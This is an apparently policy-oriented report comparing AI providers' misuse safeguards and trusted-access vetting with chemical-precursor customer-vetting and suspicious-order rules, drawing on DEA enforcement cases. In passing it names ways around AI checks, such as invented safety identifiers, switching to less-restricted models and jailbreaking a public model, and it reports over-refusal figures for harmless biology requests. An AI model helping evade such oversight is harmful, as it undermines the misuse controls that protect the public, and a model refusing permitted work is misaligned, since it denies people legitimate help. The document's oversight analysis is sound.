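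A stop also has limited effect in an API because the tools often run on the customer's own machines. OpenAI can refuse to continue the conversation but can't restore contracts the tools have already deleted. It advises developers to stop sending further actions, keep the relevant records and show the problem to whoever is responsible for the task. If their software doesn't follow these steps, some actions already under way may finish. Developers who want alerts must set them up, and an alert may not include a reason, particularly under zero data retention (ZDR).

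Two developers can therefore use the same model through the same channel and have quite different protection. They may not have intended this, since developers have ordinary technical reasons to prefer stateless requests or stay with an older API.

### Safety identifiers

OpenAI tells an API customer's users apart mainly by the safety identifier, a string of characters that stays the same for each user. *Safety checks*, an OpenAI guide for developers, recommends creating the identifier by hashing the user's email address or internal user number, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then see that one user sent a series of worrying requests without learning that person's name.

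OpenAI can enforce its rules gradually. It may first delay a user's answers while it runs additional checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it can block the user's identifier from its models, and it currently cannot unblock it. Suspicious cybersecurity activity carries a lighter penalty, a temporary loss of access after human review and warnings. Since June 2026, customers have been able to see blocked Responses API requests by identifier on a dashboard, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

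Safety identifiers are optional, but a company with many honest customers has a good reason to use them. Without them, OpenAI may respond to one user's behaviour by suspending the whole organisation's access to a cybersecurity model, rather than blocking only that user. Under the more general checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold gets a warning and then usually has seven days before it loses access.

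The weakness is that OpenAI depends on the customer to send truthful identifiers. A careless customer might send the same identifier for every user or leave it out, and a dishonest one could invent identifiers to make one heavy user look like many light ones. Even an honest customer may know little about its users. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session identifier, which may last only as long as the visit. A blocked user can also return with a new identifier if the customer lets them open another account, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this.

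A safety identifier protects the user's privacy better than an entry in a pharmacy logbook, because OpenAI receives a code instead of a name. But it is weaker evidence of who the user is, because it comes with no check of the user's identification and no criminal penalty for a false identifier.

Neither system makes it easy to follow a person from one seller to another. Someone who uses two apps built on OpenAI's models will normally appear under two unrelated identifiers. Identifiers do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's own APIs, so a customer that offers both text and images must send the same identifier to each API.

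Safety identifiers therefore work best when the customer is honest and the person misusing the product is one of its users. If the customer is dishonest, OpenAI can still judge the account by its total traffic and close it if violations continue. OpenAI needs both the identifiers and the account-wide traffic, because a customer that tags its users perfectly may still have too many who break the rules.

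### The GPT-5.5 API delay

In April 2026, OpenAI held GPT-5.5 back from the API for a day to prepare "different safeguards" for that channel. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* that the company was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale, and had promised API access "very soon" without giving a date. The article described the delay as meaningful for businesses that build on the API.

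The updated system card describes two main measures for the API, presumably in passages OpenAI added when it opened the channel. The first is the safety identifier. The second applies to customers who do a lot of cybersecurity work or whose products serve programmers. For these customers, OpenAI would either keep content that its classifiers had flagged as a severe cybersecurity risk, so that its staff could investigate, or exchange information about threats with the customer. Most other customers would continue under the existing arrangements.

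These measures help OpenAI learn who is behind a request and investigate the worst cases, without changing the model. OpenAI could already do both to a greater extent in its own apps. This supports the view that equal protection may need different measures in different channels.

However, OpenAI could hardly have designed and tested a new system during a one-day delay. It had probably been negotiating with its larger customers for a while and finished slightly late. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI treats the API as a separate safety problem, but much weaker evidence that the measures worked, since the card gives no separate test results for them.

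### When the extra safeguards begin

Providers apply their heaviest safeguards only to some models. OpenAI uses capability tiers from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks. The relevant tiers are High and Critical. In biology, High roughly means the model can help a novice with a known disease agent, and Critical that it can help an expert with a new one.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

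API models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity get additional automated checks. These differ from the checks in Codex, so safeguards depend on the channel as well as the rating. A Critical rating also affects how OpenAI handles a model before customers can use it. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

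The tier applies to a single model, not a whole family. When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, it rated both as High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, not Astra's. A developer who finds Astra's checks a nuisance can switch to GPT-6 Sol, which is less capable. That is reasonable if the ratings are right, but if OpenAI has underrated a smaller model, people who intend misuse could switch to it in the same way.

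Anthropic's equivalent is the Covered Model. Anthropic may designate a model this way when its abilities are "a substantial step up" from earlier generations and would create higher risk if misused. By November 2026 it had designated six, all Fable or Mythos models. The main consequence is that the retention rule applies to the model in every hosted channel. OpenAI's tier also switches on safeguards for a particular model, but what those safeguards can do depends partly on the interface.

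"A substantial step up" is a looser test than OpenAI's definition of Critical, and it leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion. An earlier Anthropic standard was more specific. In 2025 the company introduced real-time classifiers for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the standard whenever it could not rule out that a model had this ability.

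AI companies can act sooner than chemical regulators because they test a model before they sell it. But unlike DEA, which does not sell the chemicals it lists, an AI company sells the models it rates, and a higher rating can delay a launch or drive away customers who want fewer checks.

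## Vetting the buyer

Some users have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. A hospital's security team may need to prove that a software flaw is dangerous, and a classifier may block a vaccine laboratory's requests for help with an experiment. Before relaxing its safeguards for such a customer, a provider has to consider, as sellers of precursor chemicals do, whether the customer is who they claim to be (identity), has a lawful reason to want the product (need), and can keep it away from other people (control).

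Good evidence on one of these points can be of little use in judging the others. A chemist with a genuine passport may want a precursor to make an illegal drug, and a laboratory with a lawful use for it may leave its storeroom unlocked.

### Proof of identity

In the United States, the seller of a precursor chemical must identify the buyer, and the buyer must present proof of identity, according to the statute published on govinfo. Section 1310.07 of the federal regulations, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, gives the details.

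In a domestic sale, the buyer shows identity documents when placing the order. If the buyer is a business, the seller must also verify that it exists and appears valid. The regulation suggests looking in the telephone directory or asking the local credit bureau or chamber of commerce. If the business is registered with DEA, the seller can check the registration instead. DEA's notice *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023) suggests more modern methods, including searching online, looking at the company's social media and checking its location.

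Individuals and cash buyers must provide at least a signature, a driver's licence and one other form of identification. The extra documents make sense because an individual has no company records for the seller to look up, and cash leaves little trace.

The seller must check that a company's new representative really acts for it. For a new business customer, the seller also records who may place orders and keeps a signature, password or other identification for each person. It may ship only orders placed by these people, but it can update the list once a year rather than for every sale.

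The rules are looser for exports, where the seller can't easily inspect a foreign buyer's documents. The seller must make a "good faith inquiry", for example by consulting trade directories or an embassy's commercial attaché. It may even rely on official documents from the purchaser, which are fairly weak evidence. Exports that go to individuals or are paid for in cash automatically count as suspect, and the seller must seek clear proof, such as a passport.

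### Registration and inspection

Section 1310.07 doesn't require the seller to ask what the chemical is for. The buyer's need matters in American law mostly because sellers must report suspicious orders, and an order that makes no sense for the customer's business should raise doubts.

Control gets much more attention, at least for businesses that must register. Before registering a firm, DEA staff investigate who is responsible for it and whether it knows its duties. According to Howery, they also examine how the firm identifies customers and screens employees (which can include criminal history checks and drug tests), the building and its alarms, the supervision of staff and visitors, and the system for tracking chemicals in and out.

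DEA then returns without notice. Its work plan for the 2024 financial year called for an investigation of newly approved firms within a year, and List I businesses are due one every one to five years. Buyers that only use a chemical themselves often don't have to register, so their storerooms might never be inspected.

Sellers still have to judge each transaction when the buyer is registered, because a firm that has passed an inspection can later place a strange order. They must report any regulated transaction, including one with a registered customer, that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or other worrying circumstances.

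### Taminco's unverified customers

Taminco US, a chemical company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, had DEA registrations to make, distribute, import and export listed chemicals. It sold methylamine, a List I chemical, to foreign customers it had never checked.

The charging document in *United States of America v. Taminco US, Inc* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2015) describes about 47 loads of the chemical that Taminco sold to Mexico between October 2007 and June 2010. The company's agent there, who was not an employee, passed on the customers' names and addresses, but Taminco didn't check whether the customers existed, whether their businesses were valid or how they would use the chemical.

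Each load was about 16,800 kilograms of a 40 per cent solution, usually in 96 drums. The identification rules applied to any export of more than one kilogram.

In March 2010, Mexican authorities stopped five loads for one customer at the border. They eventually let two across but held them in Mexico. In May, a business associate of Taminco's agent took the other three from the freight forwarder on the American side. Taminco didn't find out where they had gone and never told the DEA they were missing. It resumed shipments to the same customer in June.

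The three missing loads would have held nearly 290 drums. Customs officers stopped someone trying to take five of them into Mexico in December 2011. DEA agents found six more in an Arizona storage unit the following April, but neither discovery shows where the rest went.

Taminco pleaded guilty to six counts, one for each of six loads. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Allentown Company Sentenced For Violating Procedures Related To Chemical Shipments*, the judge fined the company $650,000 and ordered it to forfeit $210,374, the price the customers had paid for those loads. Taminco also agreed to a civil fine of $475,000 over 19 shipments. The DEA let the company keep its registrations on condition that it follow stricter rules.

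The penalties totaled about $1.34 million. At the prices in the charging document, 19 loads would have brought in roughly $670,000, so the penalties were about twice the likely revenue. The punishment was substantial, but it came more than five years after the shipments.

Taminco's main mistake was to accept an intermediary's word about the buyers, a risk that AI providers also run with API customers.

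### Explosives precursors in the European Union

EU law on explosives precursors, chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives, addresses the buyer's need more directly. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides customers into members of the public, professional users and traders.

Members of the public can't buy restricted chemicals above set concentrations unless their country has a licensing scheme. An authority deciding on a licence considers the applicant's need, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and any criminal record.

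A professional user must be able to show a need for the chemical connected with a trade, business or profession, which can include farming. Anyone who intends to supply the chemical to others is not a professional user. Traders, which the regulation calls "economic operators", are businesses that put these chemicals on the market.

When a trader sells a restricted chemical to a professional user or another trader, it must ask the customer's representative for proof of identity, details of the business, and the intended use. It must then consider whether the use fits the business. A farm and a hairdresser might both have good reasons to buy restricted chemicals, but they would probably need different ones. The trader can rely on a check from the past year if the new order does not differ significantly from earlier ones.

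Online marketplaces must also take measures to help ensure that sellers on their sites carry out these checks, even though the marketplaces may never touch the goods. They don't have to interview every buyer themselves.

### AI vetting from light to heavy

AI companies use a similar range of checks. The table compares an early form of OpenAI's API verification with four of its trusted access options.

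| Access | Identity | Need | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| API organisation verification | One person's government identification | Not part of the check | Not part of the check |
| Daybreak Blue, for cybersecurity | Identity check for an individual, or review of an organisation | Authorised defensive work | Account security and a ban on outside use |
| Daybreak Red, for advanced cybersecurity | Review of a business or enterprise | Advanced security testing or research | Access only for approved staff and projects |
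| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Research that fits the institution's mission | Insider-risk controls and a named person in charge |
| GPT-Rosalind, for life sciences | Business verification and compliance screening, with a separate route for governments | Legitimate research with public benefit | Strong security and removal of users who no longer need access |

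OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for some of its more advanced API models. Someone from the organisation had to show identification from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check makes it harder for a banned customer to keep opening new accounts. However, OpenAI learns almost nothing from it about why the organisation wants the model, and it can exclude honest developers whose identification comes from an unsupported country.

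### Cybersecurity access

OpenAI's main programme for security workers is Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak. In August 2026 OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue for most defenders, such as those who review code or respond to attacks. Red is for vulnerability research and other advanced work, and gives access to models OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity.

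Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security abilities and the work they plan to do, and they must make legal attestations about their use. From 1 September, OpenAI also required every individual account in the programme to have a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. This is a stronger check than the password a chemical seller may accept for an electronic order, because a thief would need the physical device.

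After a company is approved, an administrator must still turn on access for particular users or API projects, and a Codex user then switches it on for a request. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling this access or building it into products for outsiders. These rules keep the less restricted configuration inside a small group.

#### What approval changes

OpenAI had planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then through Blue. In OpenAI's September tests, Astra completed 92 per cent of proof-of-concept exploits with Blue and 2.4 per cent without it. Defenders use these programs, which show that a flaw can be exploited, to decide which flaws to fix first. Blue also raised Astra's completion of red-teaming tasks, which simulate attacks for authorised testing, from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. With Blue, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding,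 analysing and patching flaws.

But it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of what OpenAI calls "arbitrary cyber requests". The name is slightly misleading, because the test concentrates on advanced requests such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing login systems.

The gap probably arises because safeguards are applied both in the screening around a model and in its training. When OpenAI launched the two tiers, Blue removed the screening around the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had still been trained to refuse the most sensitive requests. On the same advanced test, Sol completed 1.5 per cent without Blue and 2.0 per cent with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue therefore made a good deal of defensive work possible, but a mistake in vetting a Red customer could be much more serious because Red allowed nearly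 everything in that test.

These figures show what approved users can get from a model but don't measure how well OpenAI chooses those users. To measure that, OpenAI would need to report something like the share of approved users who later turned out to be dishonest.

The 92 per cent figure also applies to the September configuration. By the end of November, Blue approval alone gave users Astra with standard safeguards. They could get fewer refusals only if their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval.

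#### Individual and foreign researchers

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI mentions that some have Red access as an exception. Someone who works alone can therefore pass every check normally open to them and still face the same restrictions on Astra as an ordinary user. OpenAI also limits access for "high-risk" entities and jurisdictions, so a researcher in one of those jurisdictions may be unable to get access however good their record is.

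OpenAI can reasonably reply that a company is easier to hold to its promises than an individual, because it can name an administrator, separate its security work from other projects and investigate an employee. Standard Astra also supports secure code review and patching, so independent researchers still get some help.

This is a fair reason to treat individuals more cautiously, but a weak reason to offer them no regular route. Many useful security researchers work alone or in very small firms. A university or professional body could vouch for a researcher and supervise access, providing some of the control that a company does.

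#### Privacy

Vetting also requires people to disclose information. A security team may have to explain its work to a supplier, and individuals must prove who they are. Customers must arrange zero data retention (ZDR) separately from Daybreak approval. A project that uses the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model with ZDR must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Trusted access is optional, so people who dislike the checks can use the standard model, though this works best when that model is good enough for their job. As OpenAI moves more security work behind approval, people who refuse the checks can use its models for less of that work. American rules let pharmacies use their logbook records for only a few purposes. As a similar, partial remedy, AI companies could promise to use vetting documents only for access decisions and investigations, and to delete them after a fixed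 time.

### Biology access and GPT-Rosalind

Safeguards can block biologists' harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards before the model's release. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent, a difference that a laboratory using the model every day would notice.

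OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for organisations that need more detailed help from its mainline models. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The form asks about ways for staff to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

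OpenAI treats false information as a serious breach of contract and can ask for more documents, but the form relies largely on what the organisation says about itself. A DEA investigator, by contrast, visits the building. An inspector could similarly check an AI customer's login records and staff permissions without seeing any confidential research.

Established customers may have an easier route to some programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They request an application through an account representative, which a new biotechnology firm does not have. The Biology Research form is more accessible, since organisations without an OpenAI account number can still apply.

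#### Vetting in place of blocking

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relies on vetting more than OpenAI's other programmes do. It is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for life sciences and trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". OpenAI doesn't run the automated monitors that would block unsafe answers in real time.

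The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI can also look for misuse afterwards using automated classifiers, account information and specialist reviews, but these checks may find a dangerous answer only after the user has read it.

OpenAI might wrongly assume that a buyer it has approved will continue to behave well. An approved institute can hire a dishonest employee, lose a password or start a new project that nobody reviewed. A real-time monitor might catch a harmful answer in any of these cases, but the original application would be little help. Chemical law requires sellers to judge every transaction, even with a registered buyer.

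OpenAI responds by continuing to monitor customers for unresolved security problems and changes in users or purpose, and it can narrow or revoke their access. Customers must also limit GPT-Rosalind to staff who need it. OpenAI rated this version High in biology, below Critical, and did not train it specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats. The model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on some of the tests most relevant to those threats.

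These points make the lack of real-time blocking easier to accept, but they don't fully justify it. OpenAI could run a narrow monitor that blocks only help with weapons, while allowing ordinary advanced biology. It would still produce some false alarms, but specialists could probably review these quickly for a small group of vetted scientists.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic divides access more simply. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released both in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, so approval mainly changes the safeguards around it.

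A practical advantage of building Fable and Mythos on the same model, rather than training a separate specialist model, is that Anthropic learns something about both products when it tests the underlying model's abilities. The disadvantage is that every Fable user has access to a model with the same dangerous abilities as Mythos. The public's safety therefore depends on Fable's safeguards working, because vetting Mythos customers does nothing to prevent a jailbreak of Fable.

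### Customers approved by the US government

In June 2026, the US government became involved in deciding who could use new models, when President Trump signed an order creating a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary.

Anthropic had much less choice about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It took both offline that month, days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Presumably it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A nationality rule is a crude safety measure anyway, because it excludes foreign defenders and does nothing to screen out dishonest American users.

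On 26 June, the administration allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was still offline, although Anthropic had pitched it as the safer version. The government may have been more comfortable with a dangerous model limited to a few known users than with a safer one open to millions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day to roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement slightly differently, referring to partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government", which might mean anything from notification to formal approval. The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

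Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, argued that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection would apply even if the government had been right about the danger. The DEA also decides who may trade in precursor chemicals through registration, but businesses know what its investigators will examine and can prepare for it. The June customers, by contrast, came from a list that OpenAI hadn't published.

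Supporters of a limited release can answer that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, and these restrictions were brief. The government lifted its limits on both Anthropic models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

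### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google also limited a release that autumn, withholding Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cyber defenders received it first. Paid API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, but Google had given no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026).

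Google already had a way to give defenders early access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as priorities, because many people depend on their systems. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the first participants as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Starting with organisations Google already knows makes sense, but a hospital that uses another cloud company may need protection just as much.

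On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The public had waited 13 days, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Early customers may have gained a small lead over their competitors in that time, but probably not a lasting one.

Daybreak Red and GPT-Rosalind could give their customers a longer advantage, because OpenAI restricts them by design and not just around a launch. OpenAI says a purchase can't guarantee Daybreak access, which limits how much money helps. But it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which may be easier for a large company to demonstrate than a small one. Clearer criteria and an independent appeal for rejected applicants would help make competition fairer.

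## Recognising and reporting suspicious orders

Sellers of listed chemicals must report suspicious orders to the DEA, even when the buyer has passed every check. AI providers may also find that an approved customer's requests no longer match its business, but they mostly decide for themselves whom to tell.

### What a chemical seller reports, and when

Under the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a seller that notices an unusual quantity, payment method or delivery, or another sign of diversion, must first report it orally to the local DEA office. The seller must do this as early as it can and as far ahead of completing the sale as possible, which gives agents a chance to act before the chemical leaves the warehouse. Within 15 calendar days of learning of the circumstances, the seller must also file a written report explaining what prompted it, such as why the method of payment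 was uncommon.

Reporting an order doesn't automatically stop it. The regulation forbids a sale only if DEA has already given the seller the buyer's description, and even then DEA can approve the sale. But shipping a reported order is risky, because it is a crime to distribute a listed chemical with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it to make a drug.

In the late 1990s, a task force of officials and chemical companies wrote voluntary guidelines for recognising suspicious orders. DEA's *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting* lists dozens of indicators, including customers who want only regulated chemicals, give evasive answers, ask for delivery to a home address or depart from their usual orders. Under the guidelines, sellers should judge all the circumstances together, since no single indicator makes an order suspicious. This is sensible because some indicators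 are weak, such as difficulty pronouncing the names of chemicals, which an honest buyer who speaks English as a second language could easily have.

The guidelines also include a formula for distributors that process too many orders to examine each one. Suppose 50 pharmacies buy 60,000 boxes of a cold medicine from the same distribution centre in a year, and every pharmacy buys some each month. The average is 100 boxes per pharmacy per month. For over-the-counter medicines, the formula multiplies this average by eight, giving a limit of 800 boxes a month. The distributor reports a pharmacy to DEA if it exceeds the limit in two consecutive months, or in three months out of any six.

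A pharmacy that bought 700 boxes every month would never appear on the report. The distributor also sends the report at the end of the month, when the boxes have probably gone. The formula is therefore more useful for finding customers to investigate than for stopping a particular order.

### Two wholesalers that took cash

Branex, a wholesaler in Tampa, Florida, sold mostly sweets and snacks but also had a DEA registration to distribute pseudoephedrine. DEA's *Branex, Incorporated; Revocation of Registration* (2004) describes three large sales in 2000 to another distributor, Abdin. Branex had asked DEA about Abdin, and DEA had confirmed that Abdin was registered. In September, Abdin's owner collected 50 cases and paid $50,040 in cash, explaining that he hadn't had time to go to the bank. Branex accepted this explanation and reported nothing.

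DEA decided that the cash payment made the sale suspicious. This fits the regulation, which lists an uncommon method of payment as a trigger, but is harder to reconcile with the guidance that no single indicator is enough. The amount presumably mattered, since a $50,000 cash payment is a much stronger sign than a small one.

Branex's sales to shops were also strange. An expert for the government used census and market data to estimate that a typical convenience store sold about $27 worth of pseudoephedrine a month. He expected one petrol station shop to sell about $32 worth, but it had been buying $1,602 worth a month from Branex. To sell all of that at a normal markup, the shop would have needed monthly sales roughly 70 times his estimate.

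Branex's president replied that small independent shops don't supply data to researchers. That is a reasonable criticism of the method, but it can't plausibly explain such a large difference. He also said he hadn't questioned the orders because "they wouldn't be buying it if they wouldn't be selling it". The shops may well have been selling it, but Branex couldn't tell from that who the final buyers were.

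One of Branex's suppliers was OTC Distribution, a Dallas company that had lost its own registration a few months earlier. According to DEA's *OTC Distribution Company; Revocation of Registration* (2003), OTC accepted $70,000 in cash from a wholesaler in a transaction that included pseudoephedrine. Its manager, Larry Petit, said it wasn't unusual for someone going to Las Vegas to carry that much money. But he had told the buyer he would take cash "one time only", and the guidance OTC sent to its customers listed cash as a warning sign.

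OTC knew how to report suspicious transactions, because it had sent DEA five letters about others. DEA had sent OTC 14 warning letters about its products turning up at illegal sites, although the one about this buyer came after the sale. OTC objected that DEA was deciding after the fact what counted as suspicious. That is a fair concern about such an open-ended rule, but a weak defence for OTC, because the sale was suspicious under the company's own guidance.

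The two cases also show why reports should go to one place. OTC could see tablets going to Branex, and Branex could see tablets going to shops, but DEA could combine both companies' records with what police found in illegal laboratories.

### When staff clear the flags

Finished controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, come under a stricter rule, which Pillard (2017) explained in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* for the federal appeals court in Washington. A distributor must design and operate a system that identifies orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and must report those orders to DEA. It must then either refuse the order or investigate it, and may ship only if it finds that diversion is unlikely.

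The chemical regulation does not impose an equally explicit duty to investigate before shipping. The difference is smaller in practice, because DEA also considers a chemical company's monitoring systems when deciding whether to revoke its registration.

Masters, a drug wholesaler, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. It then introduced a computer program that held any order that raised a pharmacy's monthly total above its highest in the previous six months. Staff were supposed to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently, obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had recently dispensed, and check the result against the pharmacy's file.

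The program held the orders, but staff routinely failed to investigate them. They deleted some, reduced others to a size that wouldn't trigger a hold, and released others without recording any inquiry. When one pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, nobody recorded the homes' names or how many residents they had. Employees justified some orders by saying they were within the customer's limit, even though the program had held them for exceeding it. They also shipped orders "with reservation" without telling DEA about their doubts.

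DEA inspected the new system in August 2009, when it was only a few days old, so investigators could judge little more than the written procedures. They later found hundreds of suspicious orders that Masters had neither reported nor properly investigated. DEA revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld the decision.

The main legal dispute was how much evidence makes an order suspicious. An administrative judge thought Masters needed to report an order only if diversion was likely. DEA's acting head said that suspicion requires far less evidence, and the court agreed that a held order was suspicious unless staff dispelled the suspicion.

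Reducing the orders is the mistake most relevant to AI. It may have limited the oxycodone reaching the pharmacies, but it also hid that they had asked for more. An AI provider could make a similar mistake by blocking a harmful answer without recording the attempt, which would lose evidence that the user kept trying.

Masters' limit was also weak because it depended on each pharmacy's own history. A pharmacy that had ordered too much for six months could continue without triggering a hold. Comparing customers with similar customers, as the DEA formula does, would help catch this. An AI provider would do well to make both comparisons.

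Much larger companies failed in similar ways. In January 2017, the US Justice Department announced that McKesson, one of the country's biggest drug distributors, would pay $150 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. In Colorado, McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs over about five years and reported 16 as suspicious.

### How often a flag is right

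The DEA had about 3,500 chemical registrants in 2000, while a popular AI model has many millions of users. Nearly all of those users are innocent, so even a very accurate detector will flag far more innocent users than misusers.

Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to misusers. The provider's detector flags 90 per cent of misusers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The table compares this service with a trusted access programme that uses the same detector. All the numbers are invented.

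| | Open service | Vetted programme |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Misusers | 20 | 2 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 1.8 on average |
| False flags | About 1,000 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8 per cent | 47 per cent |

If the open service sent every flag straight to the police, they would receive about 56 reports on innocent people for each correct one. Automatic reporting would therefore be a bad idea, even with a detector that rarely flags an honest user.

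A flag is more likely to be correct in the vetted programme because misusers are more common there, at one account in 1,000 rather than one in 50,000. This could happen if a less restricted model attracts misusers and the vetting lets a few through. Better vetting would reduce misuse but also make each flag less likely to be correct. If only one misuser got through, the share of correct flags would fall to about 31 per cent.

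A stronger reason to vet first is that it makes investigation manageable. The programme produces about four flags, and the provider can check each one against the name, organisation and stated purpose it already has. The open service produces more than 1,000 flags, and the provider often has little more than an email address to check them against.

A second check can greatly help the open service. If human reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly pass on 2 per cent of the false ones, they will send about 16 correct reports and 20 mistaken ones. But they will also miss about two real cases. If each flag takes half an hour to review, the work will take one person nearly 13 weeks. A company that doesn't hire enough reviewers will be tempted to clear flags as carelessly as Masters did.

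This calculation assumes that the reviewers don't repeat the detector's mistakes. If a classifier and a reviewer both react to the word "pathogen", together they provide little more evidence than either would alone. Combining several indicators likewise assumes that they don't share the same mistakes.

### Who should receive an AI provider's report

The provider's own staff should normally see a flag first, because they can read the surrounding conversation and correct a mistake before it affects the user. But they may be reluctant to question a customer who pays well, so the provider should record who cleared each flag and why.

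An API or enterprise customer may know more than the provider about the person behind a request. A university, for example, can find out whether a student was working on an approved project, and it may have its own logs. OpenAI's biology customers already have to warn the company about suspected misuse. It makes sense for providers to warn customers too, unless the customer itself is the suspect, because a warning could help it hide what it has done.

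Other AI companies need to know about some cases because a banned user can go to a competitor. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. McKesson and two other large opioid distributors went further in a national settlement with American states, agreeing to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines data on where their drugs go.

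AI companies can share descriptions of an attack without much risk to innocent users. Sharing users' names is riskier, because one company's mistake could shut a person out of every major model, perhaps without an explanation or an appeal.

Police can search premises and question suspects, which no AI company can do, but a false report to the police can also do the most harm. A regulator could combine weak signals from several companies, as the DEA does with chemical reports. No AI regulator in the United States or the EU seems to have this role yet.

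### Incident laws in California, New York and the EU

Recent AI laws require companies to report incidents, which is a different matter from reporting suspicious customers.

| Law | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
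| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, whose duty began in August 2025 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, with more specific deadlines in a voluntary code |

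These three laws generally don't require a provider to report a suspicious customer. Suppose a user spends a month asking for help with a biological weapon, classifiers block every request, and the provider bans the account. The provider probably wouldn't have to report this, because nobody was hurt and the safeguards worked. An opioid distributor, by contrast, would have to report a suspicious order even if it refused to ship it.

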